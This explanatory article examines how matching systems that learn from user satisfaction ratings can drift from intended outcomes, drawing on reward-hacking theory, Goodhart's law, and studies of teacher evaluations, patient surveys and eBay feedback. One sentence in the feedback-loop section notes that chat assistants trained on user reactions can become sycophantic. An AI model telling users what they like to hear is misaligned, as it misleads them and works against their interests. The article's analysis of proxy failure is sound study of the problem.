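# Learning from user satisfaction in matching systems: how feedback distorts what the system optimises

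## How a matching system learns from satisfaction ratings

A matching system is software that decides which provider, partner, item or AI model a user gets, or sees first. Online marketplaces use one to order the sellers or freelancers in search results, dating apps to choose whose profile appears next, and some chat services to choose which AI model answers a question. The operator usually wants each match to produce an intended outcome, such as a buyer receiving the goods as described or a student learning algebra. That outcome is often slow or expensive to observe, so many operators instead ask users afterwards how the match went. The user's answer, given as stars, a survey reply or a thumbs-up, is a satisfaction rating. Once the software uses these ratings to choose later matches, the quality of its choices depends on how well the ratings track the intended outcome. The average rating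 can keep rising even when ratings no longer track that outcome.

### The learning cycle

Take a tutoring service. Its software learns in a cycle of five steps:

1. The software matches a student with a tutor.
2. The student takes the lessons and has some experience of them, good or bad.
3. The service asks the student for a rating, and the student answers or doesn't.
4. The software updates its estimate of that tutor, or of that tutor with that kind of student.
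5. The new estimate determines which tutor the next student gets.

*Matching while Learning* (Johari, Kamble and Kanoria, 2016) models such a cycle mathematically. A platform matches workers with jobs, and each match succeeds with a probability that depends on the types of worker and job. The platform knows the jobs but has to infer each new worker's type from the results of their first few matches. It therefore faces a trade-off between exploitation, making the match that looks best now, and exploration, making a match in order to learn from it. If experts can do hard jobs and novices can't, the only way to find the experts is to give some newcomers hard jobs and accept the failures. The loss from exploring is modest for workers who stay. Over a working life of N jobs, the best policy loses, at worst, on the order of (log N)/N per job compared with a platform that knew everyone's type from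 the start.

That result assumes that the platform observes the payoff of every match, which real platforms seldom do. If a satisfaction rating replaces the payoff, the same policy will maximise ratings.

### Why firms use ratings, and when ratings work

Ratings are plentiful and cheap to collect. A one-question form can come back within minutes, whereas an exam result might not arrive until summer. Customers also know things that nobody else can see. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a day-long workshop with people from seven large content platforms, compares surveys with engagement, such as clicks, likes and watch time. Someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys may like the Grammys, the artist or the dress, and a click doesn't show which. Five of the seven platforms were already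 using survey answers about single items. Several had found that at least one of their models of those answers correlated with long-term retention (whether a user comes back within a set period), though participants knew of no clear public evidence on this.

Under good conditions, buyers can learn a great deal even from biased ratings. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2023) models sellers as either high or low quality. Buyers in the model are more likely to post a rating when a purchase has taught them something about the seller, but more reluctant when what they learned was bad. The paper fits this model to eBay's records and a survey of online shoppers. After 25 transactions, which yield about 17 ratings, the chance of correctly identifying a seller's type was above 95%. A high-quality seller in the model is one who is more likely to give the buyer a good experience,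 so the outcome and the experience are nearly the same thing, and the buyer is well placed to judge it.

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. A buyer can judge a search good by inspecting it before paying, and an experience good by consuming it. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. The buyer of a credence good may never learn its quality. Health care, legal advice and repairs are the standard examples, and much teaching probably belongs with them.

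Ratings can be informative even for credence goods, where customers cannot check whether the seller was honest. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, sent undercover customers to German repair shops with computers in which the researchers had planted a fault. Shops with better ratings charged less for the same repair, although reviewers had written mainly about friendliness and whether the repair worked, and little about price. This held only for reviews that the review site Yelp classed as recommended. Among those it considered less reliable, more positive ratings went with higher prices. Friendliness may also stop being a sign of honest billing once shops discover how much business it brings in.

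### Five places where the rating and the outcome can part

Users can be satisfied even when the outcome is poor. A student can enjoy every lesson and fail the exam, and a patient can be delighted with a treatment that did nothing. A better survey would not fix this, because even complete and honest answers would measure satisfaction instead of the outcome.

Ratings measure satisfaction imperfectly, and small changes to the question can change the answer. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had often found large differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" They also found it hard to get anything other than a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale, which is why one YouTube survey offered four favourable options out of five, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding". A buyer may hold back a complaint for fear that the seller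 will retaliate. On large platforms, most users never see the survey, so the software ranks items by a prediction of how they would have answered, which adds further error. One platform put the typical correlation between its predictions and real answers at about 0.2, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in the answers.

Not all users give ratings, and if those who do differ from those who don't, the average rating suffers from non-response bias. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, describe a study that compared people's ratings of randomly picked items with ratings of items people had picked for themselves. When people chose what to rate, they mostly rated things they liked, and they were more likely to rate very good or very bad items than anything in between. An analyst can sometimes correct for this by weighting each rating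 according to its propensity, the probability of observing that rating.

A matching system receives satisfaction ratings only for the matches it makes. Similarly, a lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer sees how people perform only if it hires them. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) uses both cases to introduce the problem of selective labels, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the problem also arises in courts, where nobody can observe whether a defendant detained before trial would have turned up for it. In a matching system, the gap in the data tends to widen by itself. A tutor with two poor early ratings gets fewer students, and so fewer ratings that could correct the estimate. Testing on the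 same data won't expose the problem. Only recommended items receive feedback, as *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) observes, so an operator who adds that feedback to the test set builds the same bias into the evaluation.

*The system may change the rater.* Chen and colleagues note that users' interests shift with what a recommender shows them, and those users then supply the next round of data. A student who has had a year of easy, flattering lessons may mark down the first tutor who sets hard problems. A chat assistant that learns from user reactions can become sycophantic, telling users what they like to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests, and its users may come to expect this. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) simulated one user and one algorithm whose recommendations altered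 the user's preferences. Even in this very simple simulation, pushing up the measured score could end up harming the real goal. They regard this as a major flaw in testing algorithms on fixed datasets, where preferences can't change.

A feedback loop is a cycle in which the system's choices shape the data from which it learns its next choices. According to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), even small distortions compound over time in such a loop, so a modest error in the first month's ratings may grow.

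### Two tutors

An invented example with ordinary numbers shows how learning from satisfaction ratings can lower exam results. Tutor A satisfies 90% of students, and 50% of them pass the exam. Tutor B is more demanding, with 70% of students satisfied and 70% passing. Of the satisfied students, 40% answer the survey, compared with 10% of the dissatisfied. The service first divides 200 students evenly between the tutors. The software then learns from the ratings and assigns all 200 to A, which reduces the expected number of passes from 120 to 100.

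| | A, 100 students | B, 100 students | Even split, 200 students | A alone, 200 students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 90 | 70 | 160 | 180 |
| Dissatisfied | 10 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| Satisfied students who answer (40%) | 36 | 28 | 64 | 72 |
| Dissatisfied students who answer (10%) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Observed satisfaction | 36/37 = 97.3% | 28/31 = 90.3% | 64/68 = 94.1% | 72/74 = 97.3% |
| Passes | 50 (50%) | 70 (70%) | 120 (60%) | 100 (50%) |

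The observed score rises from 94.1% to 97.3%, and twenty fewer students pass. This pattern does not depend on starting from an even split. If a share *x* of students goes to A, the observed score is (28 + 8*x*)/(31 + 6*x*) and the pass rate is 70 − 20*x* percent. As *x* increases from 0 to 1, the score rises steadily while the pass rate falls.

The harm in this example comes entirely from treating satisfaction as if it were learning, not from the missing answers. Satisfied students are four times as likely to reply, so the survey multiplies the odds of satisfaction by four: 9 to 1 becomes 36 to 1 for A, and 7 to 3 becomes 28 to 3 for B. This inflates both tutors' scores and shrinks the true gap between them from 20 points to 7, but A stays ahead. If every student replied, or if an analyst corrected perfectly for those who didn't, the scores would be 90% and 70%, and the software would still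 rank A above B.

Non-response causes a further problem when students' response habits differ between tutors. Suppose tutor C satisfies 80% of students, and C's students are equally likely to reply whether pleased or not. C's observed score is then 80%, well below B's 90.3%, even though C's students are more satisfied.

In the last column of the table, nobody studies under B, so the software also gets no ratings of B and can't detect whether B improves. Sending one student in ten to B would fix this, but the software still wouldn't receive the pass rate, however the students were divided.

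### Proxies, reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Observed satisfaction is a proxy here, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended outcome. It is also the reward signal, the number that training pushes a learning system to raise. A service could use a different measure for each role, for instance by showing managers the satisfaction score while training the software on exam results. When a system raises its reward signal in a way that does not serve the intended outcome, researchers call it reward hacking. This requires no cunning from the tutoring software, which only compares two averages.

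Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the term its first formal definition. Call a rule for choosing actions a policy, and let *J*(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns on average. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

*J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π) < *J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π′) and *J*<sub>true</sub>(π) > *J*<sub>true</sub>(π′).

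The tutor example meets the definition, with the even split as π and A alone as π′. If the system may use any policy, including randomised ones, every proxy meets it except those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that score every policy the same. If the system is restricted to a finite list of policies, some useful proxies become safe.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) think this definition is too strict to be very useful, and they want one that excludes proxies nobody would sensibly choose. They first require the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward under a base policy, which is roughly the ordinary behaviour the designer had in mind. For example, average vehicle speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. Reward hacking then occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true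 reward than the base policy did.

The tutors fit this second definition badly. The tutor with the more satisfied students has fewer passes, so satisfaction would not qualify as a proxy when tutors are compared, though it may look like an excellent one when students are compared. Suppose that 48 of A's 50 passing students are satisfied, along with 42 of the 50 who fail, and that for B the figures are 60 of 70 and 10 of 30. These figures are consistent with the table. An analyst who looked at all 200 students would find that 108 of the 160 satisfied ones passed (67.5%), against 12 of the 40 dissatisfied (30%), and would very likely approve the survey. But the software chooses between tutors, so the comparison between tutors is the relevant one. Laidlaw and colleagues show that a penalty for straying too far from the base policy can protect the true reward when the proxy is sound to begin with.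 With these two tutors, a penalty would only slow the loss, since every student who moves to A lowers the expected number of passes.

The general warning about proxies is Goodhart's law. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Most people know it in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The name covers two different problems. In the milder one, the proxy is noisy. The highest-scoring of fifty tutors is probably good and probably also lucky, so the outcome will disappoint a little, but choosing by score is still better than choosing at random. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this regressional Goodhart and considers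 it unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest form to handle, since ordinary Bayesian statistics can discount a high score for luck. In the more serious problem, the proxy fails because somebody is optimising it. The search may reach extreme cases where the old relation no longer holds, the intervention may itself break the causal link between measure and goal, or other people may respond to the measure, as tutors would if they started handing out easy practice tests in the week of the survey. Charles Goodhart's later paper with Hennessy, *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023), models people who alter, at some cost to themselves, the data that a prediction algorithm uses.

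How hard an operator can safely optimise a proxy depends on the size of the proxy's rare, large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang model the proxy as the goal plus an independent error and examine how well the two correlate among the highest-scoring options. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this correlation fades extremely slowly as selection tightens, so the risk is small. If very large errors are common enough (a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's), the correlation can turn negative, and selecting harder then makes the outcome worse. Their rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors is that, with an overall correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% may already be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. A marketplace that shows each customer ten freelancers out of several thousand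 is selecting less than 1% of them.

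## Teachers and hospitals: satisfaction scores checked against results

Universities and health insurers often know how a match turned out, which most online marketplaces never find out. A university holds the exam marks of the students who filled in its course evaluations, and an insurer knows which patients went back to hospital. Researchers can compare these results with satisfaction scores to check whether the best-liked teachers and doctors also get the best results. The better-liked tutor in the two-tutor example did not, but that example was invented.

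### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

Comparing teachers by their students' average results would mislead, because students usually choose their teachers. If ambitious students seek out a demanding professor, their later marks will be high whoever teaches them, and the professor will get the credit. An analyst can adjust for earlier grades but not for ambition, which isn't on transcripts. When a university assigns students by lottery, the classes differ only by chance at the start, so a consistent difference in later results must come from what happened in the class.

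The US Air Force Academy runs such a lottery. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) used its records on 10,534 students between 2000 and 2007. An algorithm spreads women and recruited athletes evenly across sections and otherwise places students at random. All sections of introductory calculus share a syllabus and an exam. The professors divide the marking by question, each grading the same question for every student, so a lenient marker can't give their own class an advantage. Everyone, including future humanities majors, must then take more calculus and several engineering courses. At an ordinary university, badly taught students might drop the subject, and their failure would not appear in the data.

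Carrell and West estimated how much better than expected each calculus professor's students did, both in calculus and in later courses that build on it. The differences between professors were real but small. A professor one standard deviation above average raised marks by about 5% of a standard deviation on either measure, which in calculus is less than one point out of a hundred.

Student evaluations correlated positively with calculus results and negatively with later results. This held for all six questions that Carrell and West report, although three of the six negative links were significant only at the looser 10% level. On the question of how effective the instructor had been in "facilitating my learning", professors' ranks correlated at 0.36 with their ranks for calculus results and at −0.31 with their ranks for later results. The professor who ranked last for later results had the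 sixth-best evaluations.

Students whose professors had more than three years' experience did worse in calculus and better afterwards. Carrell and West suspect that newer teachers teach closely to the exam, which all the professors see in advance, while experienced ones teach the subject more broadly. They can't confirm this from the records. They also mention a more cynical possibility, that students with a disappointing calculus mark work harder the next year.

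The negative relationship between professors' success in the current course and their students' success later is less certain than the headline result suggests. When Carrell and West ranked individual professors, the correlation between the two measures was −0.68. But their underlying statistical model estimates a covariance close to zero, with a confidence interval that includes both positive and negative values, and its central estimates imply a correlation of only about −0.15. It is safer to conclude that success in the current course is a poor predictor of success later. The link with evaluations rests on the same estimates for individual professors, so it calls for some of the same caution.

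### The same test in Milan

Bocconi University in Milan also randomly assigned the students who entered in 1998 to a class for each compulsory course. In *Evaluating students’ evaluations of professors*, Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011) rated 230 classes by their students' grades in other compulsory courses, mostly later ones, after adjusting for class size and the mix of students. The gap between the best and worst teacher of a course averaged 23% of a standard deviation in grades, which they estimated was worth about 1.4% of a graduate's starting wage.

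A teacher one standard deviation more effective by this measure received a rating for overall teaching quality about half a standard deviation lower, enough to move a teacher from the middle of the ratings to the 31st percentile. Teachers whose students did well in the teacher's own exam got better ratings, as in Colorado. Students filled in the forms before the exam, so they weren't rewarding a generous mark, though they may have expected one. Missing forms can't explain much either, since the number completed was about 80% of enrolment.

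Braga and colleagues also tested the idea that badly taught students catch up through extra work. They recalculated each teacher's effectiveness after allowing for students' grades in all earlier courses, and the new estimates were close to the old ones.

Their own explanation is a short model. A teacher divides the course between real teaching, a share μ, and drilling for the exam. Drilling gives every student the same grade *d* with no effort. Real teaching gives a grade *h*(*e*) that rises with the student's effort *e*, with diminishing returns. The student's grade is then

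*x* = μ*h*(*e*) + (1 − μ)*d*,

and the student's satisfaction is the grade minus the cost of the effort,

*U* = *x* − *e*²/(2η),

where η is the student's ability. A student picks the effort at which one more unit gains as much as it costs, so μ*h*′(*e*) = *e*/η. Abler students therefore work harder. At that level of effort, a slightly larger share of real teaching changes satisfaction in proportion to *h*(*e*) − *d*. Students who get more out of studying than out of drilling prefer the real teacher, and the rest prefer the driller.

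An invented example, with grades on the Italian scale of 30, shows how a student can prefer a teacher who teaches them less. Suppose drilling gets any student a 24. Under a teacher who never drills, a strong student earns 28 and a weaker one 25, but the effort feels to each like losing two points. For the strong student that leaves 26, which is better than 24, so they are glad of the teacher. For the weaker student it leaves 23, so they would have preferred a teacher who drills, even though they earned a higher grade and learned more.

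Ratings matched effectiveness more closely in classes with more high-scoring students, and grades were more spread out under the most effective teachers. Both findings fit the model. Braga and colleagues also matched the forms to weather records and found that students rated their professors lower on cold and rainy days. Since students were judging a whole term, this suggests their ratings partly reflected their mood that morning.

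Braga and colleagues doubt that many people see satisfying students as the aim of higher education, though one could argue that it should be a private university's aim. A harder problem is that later grades are also a proxy. In *The Academic and Labor Market Returns of University Professors*, the same three economists linked Bocconi's records to Italian tax data and found that a teacher's effect on grades was only mildly correlated with the effect on earnings. How good ratings look therefore depends on whether one checks them against later grades or earnings.

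### Ninety-seven studies and the problem of small ones

For decades, multisection studies appeared to support student ratings of teachers. In these studies, several instructors teach sections of one course, all the students take the same test, and the researcher correlates each section's average rating with its average test score. In 1981 Peter Cohen pooled 68 such studies and found a correlation of 0.43, which textbooks and handbooks for new lecturers later cited as proof that students learn more from highly rated teachers.

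Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, re-examined these studies and found that most were small, with many comparing ten sections or fewer. With five sections, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, while with a hundred sections 0.20 is enough. If journals prefer significant results, small studies tend to get published only when their correlations are very large. A 1953 psychology study of five sections reported 0.89. Cohen had given every study equal weight, regardless of size.

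Uttl and colleagues collected 97 studies and corrected for this in several ways. One was to use only the largest studies. Another, limit meta-analysis, models how results vary with a study's precision, then estimates the result of a hypothetical study with perfect precision.

| Studies pooled | Average correlation, weighted by size | After limit meta-analysis (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's set, reanalysed | 0.38 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.42) |
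| All 97 studies | 0.23 | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) |
| The 34 that adjusted for students' prior ability | 0.16 | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.07) |

The last row matters most because hardly any of these studies assigned students at random. Without an adjustment for ability, a section full of good students can produce both high marks and high satisfaction. Uttl and colleagues conclude that student ratings are unrelated to learning, and that universities that care about learning may want to stop using ratings to judge teachers.

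However, the correction depends heavily on a few large studies. The three largest, with 190, 119 and 85 sections, all cover economics courses and come from a single paper. Their correlations were 0.04, −0.26 and −0.09. The next largest, with 82 sections, had a correlation of 0.21. Large studies may also differ from small ones in ways other than precision. Still, the old figure of 0.43 looks far too high, and even if the true correlation were 0.12, ratings would account for between 1% and 2% of the differences between sections.

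These studies mostly measured learning by a test in the same course. Ratings performed best on that measure in both lotteries, so a correlation near zero is stronger evidence against ratings than it first appears.

### Satisfied patients and the death rate

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012), the best-known medical study of this question, followed 51,946 American adults who had answered a national survey about their health care. It compared the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied quarter, adjusting for age, income, insurance, chronic illness, self-rated health and previous use of care. In the following year, the most satisfied had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission and about 9% higher spending, both in total and on prescription drugs, but slightly lower odds of visiting an emergency department. Among the 36,428 people with mortality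 data, followed for an average of 3.9 years, the most satisfied had a 26% higher risk of dying (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%).

Fenton and colleagues suggest a possible mechanism in which patients ask for tests and drugs of little benefit, doctors often agree, patients like doctors who agree, and some of the extra treatment does harm. The data contain no direct evidence of this because they don't record whether any particular treatment was necessary.

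The main objection is confounding, since illness may cause both the satisfaction and the death. Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, point out that severely ill patients get more attention and may rate their doctors more highly because of it. Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012), in *Satisfied to Death*, had already suggested that the result might be spurious. Elliott, Haviland and colleagues (2013) found some support for the objection among 402,593 people in private Medicare plans. The 12,102 who died within a year of answering a survey had reported slightly better experiences of getting care quickly, even after adjustment for several measures of health, which evidently do not fully capture how people near death differ from others.

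Fenton and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. Their most satisfied patients reported better health on average, and when the researchers left out the sickest people, the extra risk of death rose to 44%. That counts against the simplest version of the objection. But the most satisfied patients were also more likely to call their health excellent or poor, and someone can be close to death without having reported three chronic diseases in a survey. The study gives reason to distrust satisfaction as a sign of good care, but it is weak evidence that pleasing patients raises their risk of death.

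### Comparing doctors instead of patients

Sanghavi and colleagues avoided much of the problem by taking satisfaction ratings and care records from separate samples of each practitioner's patients. They used Medicare claims to measure how much low-value care the patients of over 100,000 primary care practitioners received. Low-value care meant services with no expected benefit for that kind of patient, such as prostate cancer screening for men of 75 or older, or early scans for ordinary back pain. Because hardly anyone was in both samples, the correlation could not arise simply from the same needy, grateful patients receiving more of this care and giving higher ratings.

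If ordering useless tests earned doctors better ratings, those whose patients received the most tests should have scored higher, but any difference was negligible. Doctors one tenth higher in the ranking for low-value care had ratings that differed by at most 0.005 points on a ten-point scale, except on one question about waiting times. Patients with different tastes may still have sorted themselves among doctors, and the study did not look at deaths. However, it compares providers, as a matching system would need to, because a pattern among individual users can differ from the pattern among the providers the software has to choose between, as with the two tutors.

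Several studies that compare hospitals are more favourable to ratings. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* summarises work by Tsai and colleagues, who found that Medicare spent $2,698 less per patient in the 30 days around major surgery at hospitals with better patient ratings, mostly because it spent less on follow-up care and readmissions. Boulding and colleagues, cited in *Elements of patient satisfaction*, found that patients satisfied with their inpatient care and discharge planning were less likely to be readmitted within 30 days. *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* (Price, Elliott and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the wider literature and concluded that better experiences go with better clinical outcomes, safer hospitals and less use of care. The review comes from the team behind CAHPS, the main American patient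 surveys, who have an interest in the answer but know the data well.

Confounding can make ratings look like a better or worse guide to results than they are. A well-staffed hospital may have both polite nurses and few infections without either causing the other. Lis, Patel and Gupta (2015), in *The Relationship between Patient Satisfaction with Service Quality and Survival*, had earlier found that satisfied cancer patients lived longer, but warned that these patients may have felt healthier to begin with.

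Survey wording probably explains part of the disagreement, since broad and specific questions are unlikely to predict outcomes equally well. Fenton and colleagues combined four questions about doctors' communication with a 0 to 10 score for all the care a patient had received from anyone. A score that broad can also reflect the patient's temperament, gratitude and health. A question about discharge planning concerns something specific the hospital did, and good planning may itself prevent a readmission.

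Wording can't be the whole explanation, though, because Sanghavi and colleagues used almost the same questions as Fenton and colleagues: whether the doctor listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time, plus a 0-to-10 score for all care. They got very different results by comparing doctors instead of patients and measuring useless treatment instead of deaths.

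### When Medicare paid for pain scores

Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, tied part of hospitals' payments to the hospital version of CAHPS. In the 2014 fiscal year, according to Hays (2016), the survey made up 30% of a hospital's performance score. Its questions included how often patients' pain was under control and how often staff did everything they could to help with it. Opioid overdoses were rising at the time, and many doctors objected that the easiest way to get good answers was to prescribe stronger painkillers.

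Medicare removed the pain questions from the payment formula starting in fiscal year 2018. It replaced them in the survey with questions about how staff had talked to patients about pain, and in 2019 it dropped those as well. Officials wanted to remove any possible pressure to overprescribe, but said they knew of no study that tied the pain scores to opioid prescribing. They therefore acted on a plausible incentive, without good evidence that the questions had increased prescribing, although they may have done so.

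Tying doctors' pay to satisfaction can change what they do even when the change doesn't improve their scores. Fenton and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors whose pay depended more on satisfaction were more likely to order discretionary services, such as advanced scans for recent back pain. Sanghavi and colleagues found that low-value care of this sort hardly raises ratings. These findings can both be true if doctors mistakenly believe that extra tests please patients. Patients would still get unnecessary scans, but this would not be reward hacking, since the score hardly changes.

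### When a satisfied user is good evidence

Ratings are most reliable for things the user can see at the time. Punctuality was the exception in the study by Sanghavi and colleagues. Patients of the doctors who provided the most low-value care gave scores 0.448 points lower for being seen on time, a gap nearly eight times larger than on any other measure. Patients know when a doctor is running late and whether anyone explained their medicines. Where an explanation helps them recover, their satisfaction should be a reasonable guide to the outcome.

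A delayed benefit is much harder to rate. Cadets finishing calculus could not know how they would cope with aeronautics, and asking them about their learning instead of their enjoyment didn't help. A survey a year later might capture the benefit better, although by then students would have had other teachers and fewer would probably reply.

Even users who understand the benefit of making an effort may rate a provider lower for asking them to make it. Fenton and colleagues note that doctors have to raise drug use, missed medication and the risks of treatments that patients request. A system that sends patients to the best-rated doctor may send them to one who avoids these subjects.

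Credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them, are the hardest case. A patient whose back pain fades after an unnecessary scan cannot tell that it would have faded anyway. Even unanimous five-star ratings are therefore poor evidence of good treatment, and an operator needs to audit a sample of outcomes before using the ratings to match patients with doctors.

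## eBay: dissatisfied buyers who say nothing

Many dissatisfied eBay buyers don't leave negative feedback, although they can usually tell whether a sale went well. They can see whether the item arrived and matched its photograph, so their ratings should be much better evidence than a patient's opinion of a scan. But Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, found that the median seller had 100% positive feedback, and the average was 99.3%. In October 2011, buyers left negative feedback on only 0.39% of 44 million transactions, while more than 1% led to a dispute. Even if every negative rating came from a disputed sale, around 60% of the buyers in a dispute did not leave one.

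In *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*, a later survey of the field, Tadelis rejects the quick departure of bad sellers as an explanation for the high scores, because eBay's customer service received three times as many complaints as sellers received negative ratings. Tadelis had worked at eBay, and the 2015 paper uses the company's internal records, including sales that nobody rated.

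### Counting the silent buyers

Complaining about an eBay seller can bring angry messages or worse from the seller, so disappointed buyers have more reason than satisfied ones to keep quiet. A seller with many silent buyers therefore probably has many disappointed ones.

eBay's published score, percent positive, leaves silent buyers out. It divides a seller's positive ratings by the positives and negatives together. Nosko and Tadelis proposed effective percent positive (EPP), which divides the positives by all the seller's transactions. They illustrate it with two sellers who each have 99 positive ratings and one negative. Seller A also had 20 silent buyers and seller B had 50.

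| | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive ratings | 99 | 99 |
| Negative ratings | 1 | 1 |
| Silent buyers | 20 | 50 |
| Percent positive | 99/100 = 99% | 99/100 = 99% |
| Effective percent positive | 99/120 = 82.5% | 99/150 = 66% |

Shoppers could not work this out for themselves, because eBay didn't display a seller's total number of transactions.

A little algebra shows when EPP ranks sellers correctly. Let *q* be the share of a seller's buyers who are satisfied, *a* the chance that a satisfied buyer leaves a positive rating, and *b* the chance that a dissatisfied one leaves a negative. Then

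percent positive = *qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*), and EPP = *qa*.

Suppose that *a* is 80% and *b* is only 5%. A seller who satisfies 95% of buyers then gets a percent positive of 99.7% and an EPP of 76%, while one who satisfies 80% gets 98.5% and 64%. A statistician who knew how buyers report could still learn a lot from the gap between 99.7% and 98.5%, which is why Hui and colleagues could identify sellers' types from biased ratings, but a shopper would probably see two excellent sellers. The gap in EPP is wider, but EPP ranks sellers correctly only if satisfied buyers are about equally likely to post, whoever the seller is. If a seller's satisfied buyers seldom post, the seller's EPP will be undeservedly low.

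The Chinese marketplace Taobao made the opposite assumption about silence. Tadelis describes a rule that automatically gives a seller a positive rating when the seller rates a buyer positively and the buyer leaves no feedback. If sellers A and B had rated all their silent buyers positively, this rule would give A 119 positives out of 120 (99.2%) and B 149 out of 150 (99.3%), so B, the worse seller, would have a slightly higher score.

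EPP varied widely among eBay's sellers, with an average of 64%, and its correlation with percent positive was only 0.2. Buyers were less likely to leave a negative rating, open a dispute or give low marks on eBay's more detailed rating form when the seller had a higher EPP. At least one of these happened in 3.39% of transactions. The link between EPP and these complaints is some evidence that EPP measures quality, but it leaves out unhappy buyers who did none of these things. To include them, Nosko and Tadelis looked at whether buyers came back to eBay.

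### Which buyers came back

They took a 10% random sample of people who opened an American eBay account in 2011 and bought something within 30 days, which gave them 935,326 buyers. They followed these buyers until the end of May 2014, through more than 15 million purchases from 1.85 million sellers. For every purchase they calculated the seller's EPP from earlier sales only, so that the buyer's own rating could not affect it. They then checked whether the buyer bought anything on eBay in the next 180 days.

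Buyers from sellers in the top quarter for EPP were about 4 percentage points more likely to return to eBay than buyers from sellers in the bottom quarter. This comparison adjusts for price, product category, the seller's public reputation and the buyer's experience, among other things. With EPP accounted for, buyers were no more likely to return when the seller had a higher percent positive. Buyers from sellers with a perfect 100% were about one point less likely to return than buyers from sellers below 99.4%. Nosko and Tadelis suspect that nervous buyers, who were unlikely to stay anyway, choose sellers with perfect scores.

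The effect was strongest early on. A seller with an EPP ten points higher raised the chance of return by about 3.3 points on a buyer's third purchase, but by only 0.2 points after the thousandth. This fits a model in which newcomers are still learning about eBay and judge the whole site by each sale, while experienced buyers attribute a bad sale to bad luck. The effect was smaller for the first and second purchases, perhaps because some people come for one rare item and would leave however well the sale went. Of new buyers, 38% bought only once.

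A bad sale therefore costs the platform more than it costs the seller, because buyers rarely stick to one seller. Of 38,149 people who made between 20 and 29 purchases, only 116 bought everything from a single seller. When Nosko and Tadelis repeated their analysis for returning to the same seller, the gap between the top and bottom quarters was about 2 points, half the effect on returning to eBay at all. A seller who cuts corners keeps the savings, while other sellers share the loss when the buyer gives up on the site. Economists call this an externality. Even a perfectly accurate public rating would not make the seller bear the whole loss.

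Whether a buyer returns is itself only a proxy for satisfaction, since they may come back after a poor purchase because nobody else sells the part they need. The link between EPP and return may also reflect which buyers choose which sellers. Buyers can't see EPP, but they may see things that go with it, such as clear photographs, and those who look for such things may be more likely to return anyway. Experienced buyers did not seem to pick sellers with a higher EPP, which makes this explanation less likely, but an experiment could test it properly.

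### The search-ranking experiment

From 14 December 2011 to 2 January 2012, eBay added EPP to the formula that orders search results for a random 10% of its American traffic, several million searches a day. Sellers with a high EPP moved up the page and those with a low EPP moved down. Buyers didn't know about the change.

eBay assigned browsers, not people, to the experiment, using the cookies that identify a returning browser. Someone who shopped on both a laptop and an office computer could have seen both rankings. Nosko and Tadelis therefore kept only users whose searches all came from one browser identity. That left about 1.26 million people with the new ranking and 11.5 million with the usual one.

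| | Usual ranking | Ranking with EPP |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 11,486,810 | 1,258,455 |
| Average EPP of sellers shown, weighted towards the top of the page | 60.13% | 61.85% |
| Average EPP of sellers people bought from | 61.57% | 62.27% |
| Purchases per user during the experiment | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Users who bought again within 180 days | 61.55% | 61.85% |

The treatment was weak because other demands on the search formula limited how much weight EPP could get. The average EPP of the sellers people bought from rose by only 0.7 points.

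Visits with a search were as likely to end in a purchase when eBay moved good sellers up the page as they were under the usual ranking, and Nosko and Tadelis estimated the difference precisely enough to rule out more than a small loss. The main worry beforehand had been that the change might hide the items people wanted, since the usual ranking aimed to maximise immediate purchases. People did buy from different sellers, and sometimes bought different products.

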